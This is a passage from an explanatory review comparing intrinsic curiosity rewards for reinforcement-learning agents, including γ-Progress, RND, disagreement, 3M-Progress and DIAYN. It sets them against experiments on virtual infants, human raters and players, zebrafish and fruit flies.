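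Even that interpretation may overstate the result, because the periodic sphere also gets its own predictor, and predicting a periodic object separately doesn't require a theory of mind. The result supports modeling unrelated things separately in general, which is useful for predicting people but not specific to them.

### A virtual infant and its caregiver

Three years later, Doyle, Shader and colleagues, including Yamins and Haber, tested these rewards in a setting closer to real play, and γ-Progress did badly. *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (2023) puts a virtual infant in a room with two balls and a caregiver. The infant can move around, turn, and swing two jointed arms. Like the 2020 agent, it receives positions instead of images.

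A script controls the caregiver, which watches the infant and waits for it to point. Pointing means facing something with an arm straight out for five time steps, or half a second. If the infant points at the caregiver, the caregiver starts a game of hide and seek. If it points at the pink ball, the caregiver rolls the ball to the infant, and if it points at the green ball, the caregiver throws it around the room and chases it. If the infant never points, the caregiver stands watching for the whole 200-second episode.

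Doyle and colleagues trained three agents per reward, each for 20 million steps. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the infant started a game.

| Reward | Hide and seek | Rolling | Chasing the ball | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| Disagreement | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
| Adversarial curiosity | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| δ-Progress | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| Random actions | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
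| γ-Progress | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

The ranking is nearly the reverse of the 2020 ranking. The world models learned by the RND and disagreement infants also predicted other agents' experiences significantly more accurately than those of the γ-Progress, adversarial and random agents. The δ-Progress infants also predicted well despite starting far fewer games, so starting games was not the only way to learn.

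The infants with adversarial curiosity asked for the pink ball again and again, then spent most of the game batting it back and forth between their arms. Their world models never learned to predict this well, so they kept getting rewarded. Doyle and colleagues identify this as a case of the familiar white-noise problem.

The researchers do not explain why γ-Progress started fewer games than random actions did. The γ-Progress agents' positions were much more spread out than those of the random agents, with a score of 38 out of 100 compared with 5, so they were not standing still.

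One explanation, inferred only from how the rewards work, is that γ-Progress gives an agent no reason to start a game. A caregiver that stands and watches offers nothing to learn, so there is no progress to reward until a game is under way. RND and disagreement can reward an unfamiliar or uncertain situation before the agent has learned anything from it. This can't be the full explanation, because δ-Progress should have the same weakness and still did as well as random actions. Perhaps the slowly updated old model made the problem worse, because the agent kept receiving rewards for early improvements, such as learning how its own body moves, long after it had made them.

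Another possibility is that an infant that discovered a game might soon abandon it. In *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025) argue that rewards for learning progress fade as an agent repeats a behaviour, so no behaviour lasts. But they make the same argument about RND and disagreement, which did not have this problem with this caregiver.

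The settings also differ in ways that favour different rewards. The virtual infant's room has no sphere that moves purely at random, so agents using RND or disagreement had less to get stuck on, and disagreement used ten predictors instead of three. The virtual infant also has to make interesting events happen, while the 2020 agent only has to choose which to watch, because nearly everything in its room happens whether or not it is watching. Infants at play do both, but the evidence for γ-Progress is good only for choosing what to watch and poor for starting events.

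In a second experiment, Doyle and colleagues used disagreement as the reward and varied how often the caregiver responded, from 1% to 99% of episodes. Infants with an attentive caregiver became much better at predicting balls and caregivers in lively scenes, and only slightly worse at predicting them in quiet ones. What a curious agent learns therefore depends heavily on how responsive its caregiver is, as well as on its reward.

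### Learning progress since 2020

Later work supports rewarding progress in noisy settings but does not favor γ-Progress over other ways of measuring it. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, replace the stored old model with a second network that predicts what the world model's error was before its latest update. The reward is this predicted error minus the current error. Their design combines two ideas from Yamins's group by using a network that predicts another network's errors, as in 2018, to measure progress, as in 2020.

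Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that comparing the current model with a single past one can produce a negative reward even when the model has learned something, and that using the expected past error avoids this. In experiments with noisy images, a 3D maze and Atari games, their agent explored more of the maze and scored higher in the games than agents with other rewards. They don't list γ-Progress among those rewards, so it's unclear how much the second network adds.

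Keller and colleagues included γ-Progress in their 2026 comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards, with a nearly identical design and the same γ value of 0.9995, but other rewards performed better. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, the best reward was Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's whole life. An agent that explored with this reward and then practised the game for 500,000 steps scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for one that only practised. Keller and colleagues also suggest that newer world models from Yamins's group could support better intrinsic rewards.

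Those newer models learn from recorded video and do not choose what they see. *World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (Kotar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains its model on internet video. Following the group's earlier counterfactual world modeling, it uses small changes to image patches as a stand-in for actions. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) uses 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children and leaves a learned policy for choosing actions to future work.

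## Comparison with people and animals

Kim and colleagues made a first comparison with people in their 2020 paper. They showed twelve adults a set of small spherical robots whose motion was static, periodic, random or animate, and used a mobile eye tracker to record where they looked. The adults quickly came to look more at the animate robots than at the predictable or random ones. The γ-Progress agent divided its attention in a similar way.

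The researchers call this pilot too limited for any solid conclusion about which reward describes people best. The results count slightly against adversarial curiosity, which would have kept the adults watching random motion. But adults have long known that things that move like people or animals are worth watching, so they may look at them out of habit, even if they are no longer learning anything. A longer experiment could distinguish habit from learning by checking whether people's interest in a robot fades as they learn its program. Interest that comes from habit should last, whereas the γ-Progress agent lost interest in a sphere once it could predict it well.

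### Curiosity and autism

Kim and colleagues would eventually like to use their agent as a model of early childhood. They suggest that children may differ in the signal that drives their curiosity, and that these differences might partly cause autism. A different signal would change what a child watches, and so what the child learns about other people. In support, they point out that autism is linked both to where infants look and to later social abilities. In one study they cite, infants later diagnosed with autism looked at eyes, but less and less between the ages of 2 and 6 months.

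If the hypothesis is right, an infant's gaze might give an early warning, which would be valuable because the average diagnosis comes after the age of 4. Kim and colleagues tested the idea on their simulated agents. They trained two statistical models to predict whether an agent would finish in the top, middle or bottom third. One used the share of time the agent had spent watching animate and noise spheres up to a given point, and the other used the agent's prediction losses up to the same point. The model using attention predicted better for most of the training period, and the model using losses overtook it only towards the end.

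Attention works as an early sign here because it reveals which reward an agent has. An agent that stares at noise from the start probably has adversarial curiosity or disagreement as its reward, and will probably perform poorly in the end. But the researchers gave the agents these different rewards, so the analysis assumes the kind of difference that the hypothesis proposes in children. It used no data from children, whose gaze could differ for many other reasons, such as how they perceive faces. Kim and colleagues also don't specify which signal would be associated with autism, which makes the hypothesis hard to test.

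### What adults find interesting

A much larger comparison favoured prediction error. In *Measuring and Modeling Physical Intrinsic Motivation*, Julio Martinez, Yamins and four colleagues recruited 1,800 adults online to rate how interesting physics videos were on a scale of 1 to 5. The videos covered eight kinds of scene, including toppling dominoes, rolling objects and draping. The researchers trained a world model on similar videos, calculated how much of each intrinsic reward an agent would get from watching each clip, and compared the totals with the average ratings.

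Adversarial reward was the best single predictor of the ratings, with a correlation of 0.36, which explains about 13% of their variation. A perfect theory could explain far more, because people were consistent in their ratings. When the researchers split the raters into two halves, the halves' ratings correlated at 0.935. Adding the number of collisions to adversarial reward improved the prediction more than adding any other feature, which suggests that people also enjoy watching a lot happen.

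A combination of simple features, such as the objects' positions and speeds, reached a higher correlation of 0.51. But it failed on two of the eight kinds of scene, because a feature that made one kind more interesting could make another less interesting. Prediction error was related to interest in the same direction in all eight kinds.

The correlation between people's ratings and δ-Progress, the only measure of learning progress in the study, flipped between positive and negative as the world model trained. The old model was 50,000 training steps behind the current one, so the short memory that limited δ-Progress in 2020 didn't cause this instability. The researchers did not test γ-Progress, but it would probably have had the same problem, because progress depends on what a particular learner is learning at the time. A half-trained network is improving at different things from an adult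 who has seen objects fall all their life. This mismatch affects error less, since a scene that is hard for a trained network may well be hard for an adult too.

The study is reasonable evidence that adults like physics they can't easily predict, but it is weak evidence against learning progress. It also doesn't contradict the twelve-adult pilot. The videos showed nothing like the noise spheres, and people who enjoy a surprising collision may still be bored by random motion.

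Rating a video is also different from choosing what to do. Martinez and colleagues used ratings because predicting choices would have required a model of how people plan as well as what they find rewarding. They acknowledge that the appeal of collisions may come from having people watch without being able to act.

### Learning progress and its rivals

Earlier experiments with people support several different drives. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people prefer tasks on which they expect to make progress (from Ten and colleagues, among others), that they seek novelty (including a study by Poli and colleagues), and that they seek information or control. Most computational studies of exploration, including Ten's, offered people only a few situations or actions, so the drive that best fits their behavior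 may depend partly on what the experiment allowed them to do.

Lidayan and colleagues, including Alison Gopnik, used a richer setting, the game Crafter. They let 26 children aged 8 and over and 24 adults play for up to 20 minutes, without telling them of any goal or showing a score. They then compared how much of the game each player discovered with three measures of how that player explored.

The first measure, entropy, is the variety of situations a player got into. A player who spent the whole game in one situation would score 0 bits, and one who divided the time equally among eight would score 3 bits. The second, information gain, rises each time the player tries an action in a given situation, but by less with each repeat. The first try adds log 2, or about 0.69, and the tenth adds log(11/10), or about 0.10. The third, empowerment, measures how much a player's choice of action determines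 what happens next. A situation has 2 bits of empowerment if four actions reliably lead to four different outcomes, and zero if all four lead to the same outcome.

Players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more of the game's achievements, such as making new tools. Information gain was not consistently related to achievements, perhaps because a player can raise it by trying many actions that do nothing. It was also the only one of the three measures on which the children matched the adults. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily, so Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may be the better guide early in exploration and empowerment later.

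These correlations describe what successful players did, which may not be what they were trying to do. Part of the relationship also results from how the measures were defined. Lidayan and colleagues counted the player's possessions as part of the situation, so anyone who made a new tool automatically reached a new situation and raised their entropy. The study does not test learning progress, because this version of information gain counts repetitions and doesn't measure whether the player's predictions improved.

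The study did find a difference between the children and the artificial agents that no choice among these rewards would remove. Some children talked to themselves as they played, and those who mentioned goals more often ("I need meat!") unlocked more achievements. The correlation was 0.8, although only ten children had talked enough to be included and the analysis was exploratory. Neither of the agents from Yamins's group can set itself such a goal. Most of the children had also played Minecraft, a similar game, so they started with goals that an infant would not have.

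### Zebrafish that give up swimming

Researchers can compare an agent with some animals' whole-brain activity as well as their behaviour. Larval zebrafish are transparent, so in 2019 Mu and colleagues could record roughly 130,000 neurons and as many astrocytes, a kind of non-neuronal brain cell, while a fish tried to swim. They held its head still and moved a striped pattern past it, so that the fish seemed to be drifting backwards. The fish swam to hold its position, gave up when swimming made no difference, and later tried again.

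Keller and colleagues designed a reward called 3M-Progress, short for Model-Memory-Mismatch Progress, with this behaviour in mind. Their simulated fish first learns a world model in water where swimming works normally, and the program then freezes that model. Once its head is fixed, the fish trains a second world model on what happens now. The mismatch, ε, is the squared difference between the two models' predictions. It is large when the fish swims, because the frozen model predicts movement and the new one has learned to predict none. It is close to zero when the fish rests, because the models agree. The reward is

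r = |ε̄ − ε|

where ε̄ is a running average of recent mismatches. Suppose that ε is 10 during swimming and 0 at rest. After a long swim the average is close to 10, so swimming earns almost nothing and stopping earns about 10. As the fish rests, the average falls towards 0, until resting earns almost nothing and swimming earns about 10. The fish therefore alternates between the two. Unlike γ-Progress, this reward doesn't fade with learning, because the frozen model never catches up.

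Agents with 3M-Progress settled into a stable cycle of swimming and resting within 10 million steps. Agents with γ-Progress, RND, disagreement or Pathak's reward for prediction error changed their behaviour for a while and then either swam all the time or stopped altogether. The 3M-Progress agent's swimming also followed the real fish's most closely around the moments when a fish started or stopped swimming.

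Keller and colleagues matched each recorded cell with the artificial unit whose activity correlated best with it. One fish's brain activity predicted another's almost perfectly around these transitions, and the 3M-Progress agent's activity predicted it nearly as well. The agent did much better than those trained with the other curiosity rewards and than controls such as an untrained agent and a hand-built controller based on the fish's circuit.

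The fit is impressive, but the researchers built the reward around the explanation that Mu and colleagues had already given. In the fish, one group of neurons signals that swimming has failed, and astrocytes add up these signals until they suppress swimming. In the agent, ε corresponds to the neurons' signal and the running average to the astrocytes' sum. The comparison was also uneven, because only the 3M-Progress agent came with a model of normal water, where swimming works. γ-Progress may have lost mainly because it lacked that model. The result supports 3M-Progress as an explanation of why a fish gives up and tries again, but it is weaker evidence about curiosity in general.

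### Fruit flies and recognisable skills

Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, made a broader comparison using 20 intrinsic rewards. Their data came from nine fruit flies that walked on a floating ball in the dark with their heads fixed. In one region of a fly's brain, activity 8 to 15 seconds before a turn weakly predicts whether the fly will go left or right.

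The researchers gave each agent a realistic simulated fly body and let it choose among seven movements every tenth of a second, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. Each agent trained among odours and obstacles for 50 million choices, learning only from its intrinsic reward. They then stopped all learning and put each agent on a virtual ball for nine half-hour runs.

The best match was DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", which rewards an agent for developing distinct skills. At the start of each training episode, the program picks one of 50 skill numbers and gives it to the policy. The numbers mean nothing at first. A second network, the discriminator, sees what the agent senses and tries to guess the number, and the agent's reward is

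r = log q + log 50

where q is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct number. A discriminator that is only guessing has q = 1/50, so the reward is 0. If q rises to one half, the reward is about 3.2. The agent can therefore earn more by making its skills easy to tell apart, for example by veering left under one number and right under another. DIAYN needs no world model and doesn't reward error or progress.

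Kutscher and colleagues tested how well they could predict the direction of a turn from activity 8 to 15 seconds earlier, and from the fly's or agent's movement in the same period. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fly or reward | Left turns | Right turns | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 1,362 | 2,424 | 66.5% | 60.5% |
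| DIAYN | 894 | 785 | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up | 76 | 121 | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| γ-Progress | 10,320 | 295 | 60.3% | 72.4% |
| Prediction error (Pathak) | 0 | 14,997 | not measurable | not measurable |
| DIAYN, untrained | 195 | 189 | 53.9% | 52.3% |

The γ-Progress agent turned left 35 times as often as it turned right. It was one of the few agents whose internal activity predicted later turns better than chance. Its movement predicted them even better, whereas internal activity was the better predictor in the flies and in DIAYN. The agent with Pathak's reward, which was the closest in this comparison to the 2018 agent's reward, turned only right. It was one of nine agents that either never turned or turned in a single direction.

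DIAYN's runs also varied about as much as the flies did. Some flies strongly preferred one side, including one that turned left 140 times and right twice. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may follow one persistent strategy, and that a population with many strategies explores more ground than any single fly could.

The match is less striking in the details. The DIAYN agent kept one skill for each half-hour run, so its nine runs used nine different skills, while a γ-Progress agent had only one policy to repeat. Another method that used skills this way varied much less, so this can't fully explain DIAYN's variation. The flies' preferences may also partly result from the experimental setup, since the researchers who recorded them attributed some of the bias to small differences in how they mounted each fly on the ball.

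The evidence for an internal plan is also weak. A decoder predicted DIAYN's turns with 79.1% accuracy from raw sensory data about the agent's own body, almost as well as from its internal activity. The researchers pooled turns from all nine runs, so a decoder that recognised a left-veering skill could predict many of that skill's turns without detecting a plan.

Kutscher and colleagues trained each agent only once, so another γ-Progress agent might have favoured the right or turned evenly. They also updated the world model behind the γ-Progress reward only 245 times during training, as many times as Kim and colleagues updated theirs in about 1,000 steps. After so few updates, the world model had barely begun to learn, so there was little learning progress to reward.

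### From fish and flies to infants

A good match with an animal's behaviour shows that a reward can produce that behaviour in a certain body. Brain recordings make the test stricter, because two agents can move alike for different internal reasons. But even with the recordings, a match doesn't show that the animal uses that reward. The fish study did not include DIAYN and the fly study did not include 3M-Progress, so it is also unclear whether one reward could explain both animals.

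These results are even harder to apply to infants, because Kim and colleagues' hypothesis about infants concerns learning, and neither animal study measured how much an animal learned from what it chose to do. A fly walking on a ball in the dark has little to learn about its surroundings, and a fish whose swimming has no effect soon has nothing left to learn. A reward for learning progress should fade in both situations. Its poor results there are a good reason to doubt that learning progress drives all spontaneous behaviour, but only weak evidence against the idea that it drives what an infant looks at on a playground.

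The zebrafish work may still be useful for thinking about infants, because 3M-Progress compares new experience with a fixed expectation of how the world works. Spelke's core knowledge would give an infant expectations of this kind. But Keller and colleagues' fish learned what to expect of normal water by practising a swimming task for an external reward, so its expectation was not inborn.
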